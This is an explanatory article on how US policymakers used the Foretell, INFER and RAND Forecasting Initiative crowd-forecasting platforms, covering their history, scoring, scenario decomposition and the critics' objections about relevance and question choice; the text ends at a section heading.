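# How policymakers used CSET Foretell and INFER forecasts, and the limits critics noted

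## What Foretell and INFER were

Foretell and INFER were public websites where volunteers estimated the probability of future events in technology and security, so that US policymakers could use the results. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, launched Foretell in 2020. In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk), a program of the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS). In 2024 the program moved to RAND, a policy research organization, and became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI). It closed in 2026. The software company Cultivate Labs built and operated the platform.

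The product at every stage was the crowd forecast, a single estimate made by combining many people's forecasts on the same question. People know different things and err in different directions, so combining their estimates cancels some of their errors, but not the ones they all share.

### One question from opening to score

In September 2020 the American chipmaker NVIDIA agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose chip designs are in 95 percent of the world's smartphones. Regulators in the United Kingdom, China, the European Union and the United States all had a say in the sale. It also raised a security issue, because American ownership of Arm might leave China more exposed to US controls on semiconductors. Foretell asked its forecasters about the sale on 23 December 2020, and the question they saw is still on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's website as *Will NVIDIA acquire Arm by March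 31, 2022?* (2020).

Two paragraphs of background followed the question, including NVIDIA's expectation that the deal would take 18 months. That period, counted from the announcement, ended in mid-March 2022, so the question was nearly the same as whether the company would keep to its schedule. The terms of resolution came next. Resolving a forecast question means using a stated source to settle it on a stated date, after which forecasts can be scored. The source for this question was an NVIDIA press release announcing that it had acquired Arm.

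A forecaster entered a probability between 0 and 100 percent and a written rationale. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes the process after the program changed hands. Forecasters could revise a forecast but not withdraw it, and only their last forecast each day counted toward their score. The staff asked people to return several times a month, partly because the most accurate forecasters tended to update more often. INFER's crowd forecast was at first the mean of the individual forecasts, so entries of 10, 20 and 33 percent gave a crowd forecast of 21 percent. The staff planned to switch later to methods that gave more weight to people with good records.

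The crowd forecast on the Arm question fell from 51 percent in an early snapshot, based on 38 forecasts by 31 people, to 21 percent on 17 August 2021, when Foretell stopped taking forecasts on it. By then, 141 people had made 466 forecasts. The early snapshot is in a data file in the forecaster Nuño Sempere's code repository, under *Updated polymarket & elicit fetchers*. NVIDIA and SoftBank, Arm's owner, abandoned the deal in February 2022, and the program resolved the question as a "no" on 8 February.

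Scoring could then begin. The Brier score, which weather forecasters also use, takes the gap between the stated probability and what happened, squares it, and adds up the squares for all the possible outcomes. An outcome that happened counts as 1, one that did not counts as 0, and a lower score is better. For the crowd's last forecast on Arm and its early one, the sums are:

At 21 percent: (0.21 − 0)² + (0.79 − 1)² = 0.088  
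At 51 percent: (0.51 − 0)² + (0.49 − 1)² = 0.520

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2. Some people count only the first term, which halves every score. The platform seems to have counted both, because one forecaster's RAND Forecasting Initiative profile lists a relative Brier score of 1.26 on the Arm question. If that is the forecaster's error minus the crowd's, as the name suggests, it could not exceed 1 with only the first term counted. The program ranked people by this relative score, which makes sense because forecasters can get good raw scores by sticking to easy questions.

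The crowd's forecasts could also be wrong. In November 2020 Foretell posted *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2020), a question about sales of semiconductor chips to China in the first half of 2021. Forecasters divided their probability among five ranges, and the answer was to come from a United Nations trade database. The final crowd forecast put 11 percent on the highest range, above $5.7 billion, which turned out to be correct. By the plain Brier formula the crowd scored about 1.02, worse than the 0.80 it would have scored by putting 20 percent on each range. Only 62 people had forecast on the question. One bad forecast proves little about crowds in general, and a far larger study, reported by EconoTimes in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), found that forecasts on about a million questions generally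 matched how often events occurred, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

A forecast's meaning depends on the wording of the question's resolution terms. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) defined an invasion as at least 50,000 Russian troops, under Russian insignia, entering Ukrainian territory outside Crimea. A smaller incursion would have resolved the question as a "no", even if policymakers considered it grave. The final crowd forecast was 89 percent, and the invasion happened. However, the path of a crowd forecast over time is a better guide to foresight than its last value. This question was still open when the full-scale attack began on 24 February 2022, so the final figure may include forecasts from people who had already read the news.

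The idea built on earlier government research. Between 2010 and 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament. The winning team showed that volunteers with some training, working in teams and with extra weight given to the best of them, could beat a simple average of ordinary forecasters by a wide margin. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, describes the team's methods. Policymakers were a natural audience because the questions were much like those that officials put to intelligence analysts, and anyone could check the numerical answers afterwards.

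### Three institutions in six years

Foretell's first scoring season began in February 2020, and the site launched publicly on 8 June. Funding for the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), the government's own classified forecasting platform, ended the same year. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) described the site as a pilot project to explore what the technology and security landscape would look like in 2025. Forecasters would address that question indirectly by forecasting metrics, which are measurable events or quantities, such as annual US-China trade, that stand for something nobody can measure directly. The forecasts would indicate to policymakers which of several possible futures was approaching. CSET's analysts and outside experts were to propose those futures. The launch announcement offered Foretell as a resource for government analysis but did not promise that officials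 would choose the questions.

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, funded CSET. It had recommended $55 million over five years to launch the center, according to a copy of the funder's text on Granted AI, a grants database. CSET's first head was Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA.

The promise to government became much stronger when the program changed hands. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022) told the site's forecasters on 31 January that US policymakers would define INFER's questions and that the results would "directly support future policy guidance and resource decisions." Adam Russell was the chief scientist of ARLIS, one of 14 university research centers affiliated with the Department of Defense. More than 2,000 people had forecast on Foretell by then. INFER's first topics were American competitiveness in AI,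 advanced computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change.

INFER also had a research purpose. According to Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd*, it aimed both to supply federal agencies with forecasts about US technology and to learn how to get such forecasts from a large group of people with little training in the subject. Russell thought that detailed technical explanation takes experts, but that expertise is a poor guide to who will forecast accurately. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting* still advised officials to listen to both groups, using the crowd to check expert opinion and the experts to help choose the questions. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) also treats forecasting as an addition to intelligence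 analysts' established methods.

Philanthropy paid for INFER, although ARLIS is a defense-funded laboratory. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $7,993,780 over two years for "two forecasting platforms" in a project led by Russell. *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*, a grant record from Open Philanthropy's partner foundation Good Ventures, dates the award to September 2021, four months before the takeover became public.

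It is unclear what became of a platform inside government. In August 2022, INFER's staff wrote in the present tense about separate platforms for participants inside and outside the US government. But in a notice of INFER's move to RAND, last updated in September 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) described INFER as a public site "with the goal of expanding to government classified sites in the future." Both statements could be true if the inside platform was unclassified. By the program's own account, classified sites were still a goal when INFER ended.

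RAND took over the platform in 2024. It partnered with Cultivate Labs in February to rebrand it and launched the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) in September, according to the initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). The stated goal was to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. RAND's analysts now forecast alongside the public. The platform was part of a wider offering that RAND said was for warfighters, the intelligence community and analysts across government.

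Matheny was by this time RAND's president. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* records a gift of $3.4 million over two years, made in August 2024 for him to spend at his discretion. He assigned it to a forecasting platform that would "inform RAND's work." Russell, by contrast, had described INFER as taking questions from policymakers and sending the answers back to them. At RAND, forecasts would often go first to a researcher, who might use them in a study that an official might then read. RFI also collected forecasts for at least one government stakeholder, meaning an official or expert with a professional interest in the question, so the direct route remained.

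That gift brought Open Philanthropy's support for the INFER and RAND stages to about $11.4 million, on top of its money for CSET. None of the agencies that the program hoped to serve is among the platform's named funders at any stage. Agency contracts and renewals are at least a rough sign of official demand, and a grant from a foundation with a special interest in forecasting is weaker evidence of it.

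### The closure and the archive

RAND has not publicly given a date or reason for the closure. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's site now carries a notice that the program "has concluded", above a permanent read-only archive. The program closed sometime between March and the end of July 2026. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), a press release from March, still listed the initiative among the work of its Global and Emerging Risks division, and the closing notice was online by 1 August. The March date is the less certain limit because standard descriptions in press releases can be out of date.

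The timing suggests that a loss of funding may have contributed to the closure. Coefficient Giving, the successor to Open Philanthropy, lists its Forecasting Fund as inactive from 30 March 2026, and the two-year RAND gift was due to end that August. However, neither organization has linked the closure to either event, and Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

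The archive lists the program's totals as 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts, 409 published questions and 298 scored ones, over seven seasons. These totals almost certainly cover Foretell, INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) together, because the archive includes questions from 2020, such as the one on Arm. The season count also fits a 2020 start. The first season in the RFI standings opened on 24 February 2020, and at roughly one season a year, 2026 would be the seventh.

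Forecasters made an average of 59 forecasts each, but few people took part at any one time. The same standings rank 152 forecasters for the 2020 season, 397 for 2021, 450 for 2022 and 375 for 2023. Some people may have forecast without earning a rank, but the number active in a given year seems closer to several hundred than several thousand, and a single question could have 62 forecasters.

The program did not score 111 of its published questions, more than a quarter of the total. Some presumably had deadlines after the platform shut, and others may have been impossible to resolve. Anyone can still look up the outcomes and daily crowd forecasts for the 298 scored questions. The public archive does not include the individual forecasts or the 183,752 rationales, although INFER had told forecasters that sharing more of their reasoning would make the data more useful to policymakers.

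## The developers' case: breaking strategic questions into measurable parts

Officials have to plan around strategic questions, such as whether tensions between the United States and China are rising, that can't be checked in the way one can check whether NVIDIA bought Arm. CSET used issue decomposition, which means breaking a strategic question into smaller questions that people can forecast and later resolve. This simplified a proposal by Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who co-led the team that won the ACE tournament. Tetlock wanted clusters of short-term questions that would together make one side of a large debate more plausible. CSET tried the idea twice, first with parts its own analysts chose and then with parts drawn from interviews with people in the debate.

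### Three scenarios for 2025

*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three possible worlds in 2025, which differ in US-China tensions and the strength of the American AI industry. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise while the industry booms, and the Pentagon and AI companies are deeply divided. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry grows with the help of remote, global workforces. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the economy weakens and AI companies rely more on defense money. Page, Aiken and Murdick left out a fourth world, with easing tensions and a declining industry, because they judged it unlikely after consulting experts.

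Each scenario requires different policies. A remote AI workforce, for instance, would change what immigration rules can achieve. Officials can hedge by choosing policies that work tolerably in every scenario, but these work less well in any one scenario than policies designed for it. Officials need to hedge less as one scenario becomes more likely than the others.

To find out which scenario was approaching, the authors split each one into predictors, the near-term trends that would lead to it, and then found metrics for each predictor. Rising US-China tension was a predictor of two scenarios and had four metrics: trade between the countries, the share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Foretell's forecasters predicted the future values of the metrics. At the time, about 1,000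 people were registered, mostly graduate students.

A forecast of trade in 2021 means little to someone who does not know what to expect. Page and colleagues compared the crowd forecast with a projection from past data, made with exponential smoothing, which extends a series forward and gives recent values the most weight. Trend departure is the gap between the crowd forecast and that projection, divided by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval. They described it as a surprise factor, a signal that an analyst should stop and reconsider.

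For 2021 the crowd forecast $505 billion of trade in goods, $142 billion below the projection. The authors also applied the measure to the actual figure for 2019, which was $109 billion below its projection:

2021 forecast: $142 billion ÷ $156 billion = 0.9  
2019 actual: $109 billion ÷ $71 billion = 1.5

The 2019 shortfall was smaller in dollars but scored higher because trade had followed a steady path until then, which made the interval narrow. The 2019 drop made the series more erratic and widened the interval for later years. A value at the interval's edge scores 0.5 because the divisor is the interval's full width. Both figures fell well outside the range that past data suggested.

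Dividing by the interval also puts dollars, visas and opinion polls on one scale, so an analyst can average them. The authors used a simple average for the tension predictor, then showed how the result would change for someone who thought trade especially important and the airspace incursions unimportant.

| Metric of rising tension | Trend departure | Equal weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
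| Falling US-China trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Falling share of O visas to Chinese nationals | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
| Growing unfavorable opinion of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| Growing Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| **Average** | | **0.6** | **0.8** |

The zero for incursions means that the crowd expected incursions to follow their existing trend, not that it expected calm. If tensions had risen steadily for a decade and kept rising at the same rate, every metric would score zero. That is reasonable for a warning system, which is meant to flag changes in trend, but it makes the index a poor guide to how tense relations are.

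The authors read their results as a close contest between the two scenarios with rising tensions. They did not combine the predictors into one score per scenario, because with so few metrics that would have magnified any errors in choosing and weighting them. They were right to be careful, because a simple average of the published predictor scores, with the sign reversed wherever a scenario called for the opposite trend, puts the scenario they thought least likely first. "Virtually Integrated" scores 0.9, "Tense Economic-Security Balance" 0.3 and "Domestic & Securitized" −0.9. One metric causes the reversal: the share of software engineering jobs open to remote work, for which the crowd's forecast in the first year of the pandemic had a trend departure of 5.2. Page and colleagues argued that debatable technical choices would matter little because they were looking only for big changes, but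 the ranking of the scenarios depends on how an analyst treats the biggest change.

The developers hoped the method would help analysts who disagreed about the future find the specific, measurable point on which they differed. They also hoped that two officials who disagreed about whether the "Domestic & Securitized" scenario was coming, but agreed on what to do if it came, could watch dozens of continuously updated metrics for warning signs.

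### How the trade forecasts turned out

Trade would have set off a false alarm in that warning system in 2021. The U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis reported in *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December 2021* (2022) that the US exported $151.1 billion of goods to China in 2021 and imported $506.4 billion. The total of $657.5 billion was about $10 billion above the projection of $647 billion and more than $150 billion above the crowd forecast. On the developers' scale, actual trade was less than 0.1 above the trend.

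If the trade forecast is replaced with the actual figure and the other three metrics stay the same, the simple average for rising tension falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The alternative average falls further, from 0.8 to 0.3, because trade makes up half its weight.

The result for 2020 is less clear. Actual trade was $560 billion. *Future Indices* gave a crowd forecast of $491 billion and a projection of $622 billion, so the projection was slightly closer, missing by $62 billion against the crowd's $69 billion. When CSET later assessed the same year, it used a crowd forecast of $510 billion and a projection of $635 billion, which made the crowd closer by $25 billion. The crowd may have updated its forecast as monthly trade data came in, in which case the later figure partly reflects data that had already been published.

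Forecasters raised their estimates. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2021), their mean forecast for 2021 had reached $524 billion by the time they were forecasting 2022, which was still more than $130 billion too low. They gave a 56 percent chance that the 2022 total would fall between $525 billion and $650 billion, and a 30 percent chance that it would fall in the next range up, which it did.

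A perfect trade forecast might still have misled an official who took rising trade as a sign of easing tensions, because trade and tensions can rise together. The Congressional Research Service (2022) judged that Chinese industrial policy and data restrictions appeared to have made commercial ties with China riskier, even as some US firms increased their exposure.

### Sixteen metrics against their trends

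One bad trade forecast is weak evidence about the method. CSET ran a broader test once 16 of Foretell's metric questions had resolved. For each question, CSET's analysts measured the crowd's error as the difference between the departure from trend that the crowd had forecast and the one that occurred. The projection's error was the size of the actual departure, since a projection assumes the trend will continue. A question counted as a tie if the two errors were within 0.1 of each other.

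The crowd's forecasts were more accurate than projections from historical data in both published versions of CSET's analysis, although the numbers differ. *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* gives a mean error of 0.34 for the crowd and about 0.56 for the projections, with eight wins, three losses and five ties for the crowd. The version in the RAND archive gives mean errors of 0.28 and 0.54, with nine wins, two losses and five ties. One reason for the difference is that the reported figure for Pentagon spending on AI contracts changed, which neither version explains. One version put spending below the projection and listed it among the crowd's biggest misses, while the other put it above the projection and close to the crowd forecast.

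The crowd's largest advantage over the projection was on remote software jobs, where the projection was off by 1.6 and the crowd by 0.1. That metric accounts for about a third of the crowd's total advantage in the archived version. Without it, the crowd would still have led, by 0.28 to 0.47. The crowd also did reasonably well on two of the tension metrics. It expected fewer visas for Chinese nationals and worse American opinion of China than past data suggested, and both happened to a greater degree than it had forecast. Its misses included facial recognition, where it expected company funding and negative news coverage to stay on trend, but both fell well below the trend.

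CSET urged caution because the sample was small and the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions also stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters could have looked at early data. For the questions most at risk of this, the analysts checked earlier crowd forecasts and found no material difference.

The bigger problem is that the test compared the crowd with a weak baseline. The formula used data from before the pandemic, so it could not account for office closures, and anyone reading a newspaper in 2020 could have made a better forecast about remote work. The test is decent evidence that people add something to extrapolation, but an official would want to know whether the crowd adds something to the judgment of a well-informed adviser. Page and colleagues had planned to compare the crowd with subject-matter experts during the pilot, but this analysis did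 not include any experts.

### Letting the people in the debate choose the parts

Page (2021) acknowledged in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* that even accurate forecasts are of little use to policymakers if the metrics do not match how they think about the question. He therefore began with the stakeholders in one question, the future of the Department of Defense's relationship with Silicon Valley. Google employees had protested their company's work for the Pentagon in 2018, and opinions differed widely on how deep the rift was and whether it was closing.

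The results come from 17 stakeholders. The published list has 19 names because some people gave only an interview or answered only the survey, and Foretell's *What is the future of the DoD-Silicon Valley relationship?* notes that three more asked for anonymity. Those named include Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Trae Stephens of the defense company Anduril, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force officer who had worked at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Michael Brown of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Bess Dopkeen of the House Armed Services Committee were the only two people named who had current government posts. Two others worked at CSET.

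Page used the interviews to identify two measures of the relationship (contracts and the Pentagon's access to technical talent) and six factors that might affect it, such as Chinese military aggression and employee protests. He then chose 19 metrics to represent these measures and factors. The stakeholders forecast all 19 in a survey, and so did the public on Foretell, where 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts by 4 November 2021.

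Most usefully, the survey separated two reasons for disagreeing. People may expect different events, which Page called a forecast disagreement, or expect the same events but differ about the consequences, which he called a factor disagreement. For example, 82 percent of stakeholders thought more Chinese military aggression would bring the Pentagon and Silicon Valley closer. If two of them still disagreed about the relationship, they may have expected different amounts of aggression, and a crowd forecast could help settle that. But 24 percent thought a stronger US tech sector would improve the relationship and 29 percent thought it would worsen it, a disagreement that a forecast of the sector's strength cannot settle.

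Page split the stakeholders into ten who expected the relationship to improve over five years and seven who expected it to stay the same or worsen. The two groups' forecasts differed by a statistically significant amount on three of the 19 metrics, and on all three the crowd's forecast was closer to that of the less optimistic group.

| Metric | Expected improvement | Expected no improvement | Crowd |
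|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of five big tech companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Annual Pentagon contracts with those companies, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

These results favor the pessimists, but only weakly. The revenue forecast is not evidence about the relationship either way, because the stakeholders could not agree on whether a stronger tech sector would help it. The contracts result is close to circular. The survey defined an improving relationship as a greater exchange of resources such as technology and talent, so people who expected improvement would expect more contracts too. The contracts question does at least turn a vague hope into a dollar figure that someone can check. The crowd was more optimistic than the stakeholders about employee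 protests. It put the chance of one against Pentagon work at a big tech company within a year at 25 percent, while the stakeholders' average was 46 percent.

Page reported no correction for making 19 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result on average, and three or more about 7 percent of the time if the metrics were independent. The groups had ten and seven people, so one or two unusual answers can move an average a long way. Page did warn readers about the differences that fell short of significance, which included his main example of a factor disagreement, the split over the tech sector (p = 0.07).

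### Checking the study's forecasts

On both of the forecasts compared here with later data, the crowd backed the group that came closer, but it still missed by a lot. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024) found that 27 percent of Americans had "some" confidence in the military and 11 percent had "very little". By Page's definition, 38 percent therefore had low confidence, while the crowd had forecast 31 percent. That forecast amounted to no change from 2021, when the figure was also 31 percent, according to Gallup's *Military and National Defense*. The share with low confidence was still 37 percent in June 2026, according to Gallup.

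The five companies reported combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion in their filings for July 2023 to June 2024: $604 billion for Amazon, $386 billion for Apple, $328 billion for Alphabet, $245 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta, formerly Facebook. The crowd's forecast was too high by about a third, and the optimists' by about half. The crowd had been closer over shorter periods. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and Microsoft* (2021) shows that forecasters gave their highest probability, 48 percent, to the correct range for the second half of 2021, above $680 billion.

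So the crowd could identify the more accurate side of an argument when both sides were wrong. An official who used its forecasts to judge between the two groups would have learned which to trust more, but would have planned for tech company revenue $600 billion higher than it turned out to be.

The comparison also gave the crowd an advantage, because stakeholders answered only once while Foretell's forecasters could keep updating. After the stakeholders answered, new data showed that funding for private US tech companies had jumped 25 percent in a quarter, and the crowd's forecast ended up far above theirs. Page acknowledged that the new data had probably influenced the crowd. He also thought the jump showed why written forecasts are useful, because without them nobody would have noticed how surprising it was.

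Some of the metrics were indirect measures of what they stood for. One measure of the Pentagon's access to talent was the share of Carnegie Mellon University computer science graduates whose first job was at a company with a Pentagon contract. By that measure, a graduate who joins Amazon to work on its shopping site counts the same as one who builds software for the Air Force. Page chose the university partly because it publishes unusually detailed data on where its graduates go. He had to drop a twentieth metric, based on an index of geopolitical risk, because the index's makers substantially changed their method after Foretell had published the question.

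Several stakeholders named influences that Page found difficult to measure: regulation of AI at home and abroad, the Pentagon's culture, and the obstacles facing companies that do not usually do defense work. Yet a company deciding whether to bid for a Pentagon contract may care more about how hard the process is than about Chinese flights near Japan. Page recommended using forecasts alongside qualitative methods such as scenario planning, which would bring these influences into the analysis but leave officials to decide how much weight to give them.

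He hoped stakeholders would see from the results where they were outliers and adjust their views, reducing overall disagreement. He reported no second survey to check whether anyone did. In *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues*, Foretell nevertheless offered the method for other topics, suggesting the US tech workforce and semiconductor trade policy.

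Page proposed improving the method by adding conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if the government adopts a policy and what will happen if it does not. These would bring forecasting much closer to the choices officials make. Foretell had already tried something similar with the 2020 presidential election. In CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China*, the crowd expected 74 percent of Americans to view China unfavorably in 2022 if Donald Trump won and 68 percent if Joe Biden won. Because Biden won, only the second forecast could be checked against the outcome. The same would be true of any policy, so analysts could check the crowd's forecast for the option the government chose, but not its estimate of the difference between the options.

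## The critics' case: relevance, question choice and short horizons

Page's proposal for conditional forecasts addressed a problem that critics saw across crowd forecasting: even an accurate forecast may not affect what an official does. Some forecasters criticized Foretell directly, mainly for its scoring and incentives, but most complaints about usefulness were about crowd forecasting in general or the platforms that US intelligence agencies had tried earlier. Little public criticism mentions INFER by name.

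### Accuracy without a decision

In 2020 Foretell asked how many US job postings requiring machine learning skills would appear between July and September. The crowd's median forecast was 37,271, about 5 percent too low; the actual number was 39,364. Foretell asked the question because it saw postings as a reflection of employers' priorities and a hint of future research.

It is hard to think of a decision that this accuracy would help. An official considering more visas for AI specialists would want to know whether employers could fill the jobs with workers already in the country, and how many specialists a new visa would attract. An official setting a research budget would be unlikely to choose differently if there were 37,000 postings rather than 39,000. CSET used the metric as one of three signs of commercial investment in AI research. In October 2020 Page and colleagues gave it a trend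 departure of zero, meaning that no change in the trend was expected. Officials therefore had no new reason to reconsider anything, and apart from some reassurance, they could have learned as much from the projection.

A more precise probability helps only if it could change whether an official acts. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and would prevent a $100 million loss. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 30 percent, so it matters whether that chance is 20 or 40 percent. If the precaution costs $5 million, it is worth taking at either probability. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals. One argued that most high-stakes choices do not depend on the difference between 20 and 40 percent. The researchers were more hopeful, citing experimental evidence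 that even finer differences can influence such professionals' decisions.

In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a former UK Treasury official who now directs the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, argues more broadly that senior officials often do not know which risks to examine, so forecasters give them precise answers to questions they never asked. On this view, a probability is most useful when two people in the same room discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, because they then have to explain why.

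Conditional forecasts best answer the relevance objection because they start from the official's options. *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny 2022), a paper for the foreign policy think tank fp21, suggests making one for each policy under consideration and one for leaving things as they are. Officials would first have to state their goals in falsifiable terms, which Spokojny thinks would be a major improvement in itself. He also expects them to resist this as an intrusion, and he notes that nobody has rigorously studied how well conditional forecasting works.

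In early 2021, before the Senate voted on whether to convict Donald Trump of inciting insurrection, Foretell asked how bipartisan the Senate would be over the next two years if it convicted him and if it did not. Foretell measured bipartisanship with an index based on bill sponsorship. The median forecasts were 0.12 with a conviction and 0.07 without one. The difference was not an estimate of what convicting Trump would achieve, though an official could easily read it that way. Conviction required at least 17 Republican votes, and a Senate with 17 Republicans willing to cast them would probably have been more bipartisan anyway. The same problem arises whenever the conditions that lead a government to choose a policy also affect the outcome.

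### Why earlier platforms went unused

The best evidence on what officials thought of crowd forecasts comes from interviews by Samotin and colleagues, who wanted to know why intelligence agencies had made so little use of the ICPM and the methods developed in the ACE tournament. The ICPM was a prediction market, in which participants traded options whose prices served as probabilities. If an option that paid $1 if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon traded at $0.60, the price implied about a 60 percent chance of a test. Participants traded with points instead of money.

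The ICPM collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and later research found them more accurate than predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence products cited the market over its lifetime. No interviewee knew of any attempt to put forecasts from ACE-style polls into finished reports.

The researchers conducted 25 structured interviews of 30 minutes each between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in roles from regional analyst to national security advisor. The main question was how to get new crowd forecasting initiatives past the research stage and make them permanent. Each researcher separately compared the answers with five possible barriers from earlier scholarship, and the three then debated their differences until they agreed. They counted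 a barrier even if only one of them thought an answer related to it, and answers matched an average of 1.8 barriers per interviewee.

| Barrier | Share of interviewees | Number | Common theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | 15 | Analysts gain nothing by using forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | 14 | Decision-makers do not see how to act on a probability |
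| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | 12 | Analysts and officials do not know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | 2 | Busy analysts have no time to experiment |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | 2 | People distrust unfamiliar methods |

The order of the top three barriers means little, because a difference of 15 people to 12 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). The gap between those three and the bottom two is much too large to be due to chance. But the researchers' main question was about remedies, so they often had to infer the problems from what people proposed. They also found most interviewees through forecasting projects, academic contacts and referrals, and they acknowledged that the group was probably not typical of intelligence professionals.

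The ICPM's history helps explain the bureaucratic barrier. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took on the ICPM, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their research mission. Some interviewees thought that middle managers feared a permanent record of their errors. One former skeptic had assumed that the forecasters were bored colleagues without real jobs.

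Samotin and colleagues considered lack of interest the most basic problem. Most interviewees who raised it thought a senior "champion" could solve it by asking to see the forecasts, which would give analysts a reason to include them in briefings. This would not make a badly chosen question useful, however. Sixty percent of interviewees also favored requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

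The study concerns the ICPM and ACE, so it applies to INFER only by analogy. Unlike those programs, INFER was public and offered officials a role in choosing questions. Its openness matched what many interviewees wanted. Of the 18 who gave a view, nine favored only an unclassified platform and six favored having both classified and unclassified platforms. INFER's institutional position was less promising, because its home, ARLIS, was affiliated with the Department of Defense. No interviewee proposed that department as the home for a future platform, and three said it would be a poor one.

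### Who chooses the questions

Program staff have good reasons to prefer questions with clear answers, because they have to resolve every question, defend the result to forecasters and publish scores. One Foretell question was whether Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea in the second half of 2021. Only weapons fired with lethal intent counted, so water cannons, rubber bullets and ramming did not. This rule made the question easier to resolve, but an official managing a maritime dispute would also want warning of the acts it excluded.

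Foretell's developers knew about this trade-off. Page and colleagues quoted Tetlock and two other forecasting researchers, who observed that making questions specific enough to resolve rules out the "big" ones. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) made the same point when reporting on CSET's method of breaking issues into parts. The risk in that method is that staff choose the parts they can measure, as CSET's analysts did with job postings.

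Eli Lifland, who had forecast on Foretell since mid-2020, wrote in *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* that he knew of few cases in which crowd forecasts on any platform had affected important decisions. He also thought too many questions called for extending a trend, which rarely gives anyone a reason to act. Most of his examples came from Metaculus, another forecasting site. He praised Foretell for focusing on one important area and for working with stakeholders on the Pentagon-Silicon Valley questions.

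The obvious remedy is to let users help write the questions, as INFER promised at its launch. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal by Turan, Hickman and Barrett for the administration that took office in 2025, argued that IARPA's tournaments had chosen questions that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of relevance to policy. IARPA needed many questions in a short time to measure the crowd's accuracy. *Collaborative Intelligence* proposed a new program, run by an experienced research center such as RAND's forecasting initiative, in which staff from bodies like the National Security Council would help develop the questions. The forecasts would go into regular intelligence briefings, and a later review would examine whether they had influenced decisions.

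But users cannot always supply the right questions. According to the Swift Centre's director, people who had built AI forecasting tools found that officials mostly wanted help working out what to ask. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman address this in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint project of RAND's initiative and Metaculus, by bringing officials, subject experts and forecasters together. The group breaks scenarios into forecast questions, much as CSET did, but gives priority to questions with a high value of information, meaning those whose answers would most change people's beliefs about the larger issue. As forecasts change, the group revises the scenarios and briefs policymakers. One co-author, summarizing the paper, conceded that narrow forecast questions are "not that useful in isolation".

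Some evidence suggests that choosing questions this way helps. One experiment measured how much eight skilled forecasters expected the answer to each question to change their estimates of the long-term risk of human extinction from AI. By this measure, questions from structured interviews with experts were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This is a reasonable test of whether a question is relevant to a belief, but it does not show that the answer would change what an official does.

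### Short questions about a distant future

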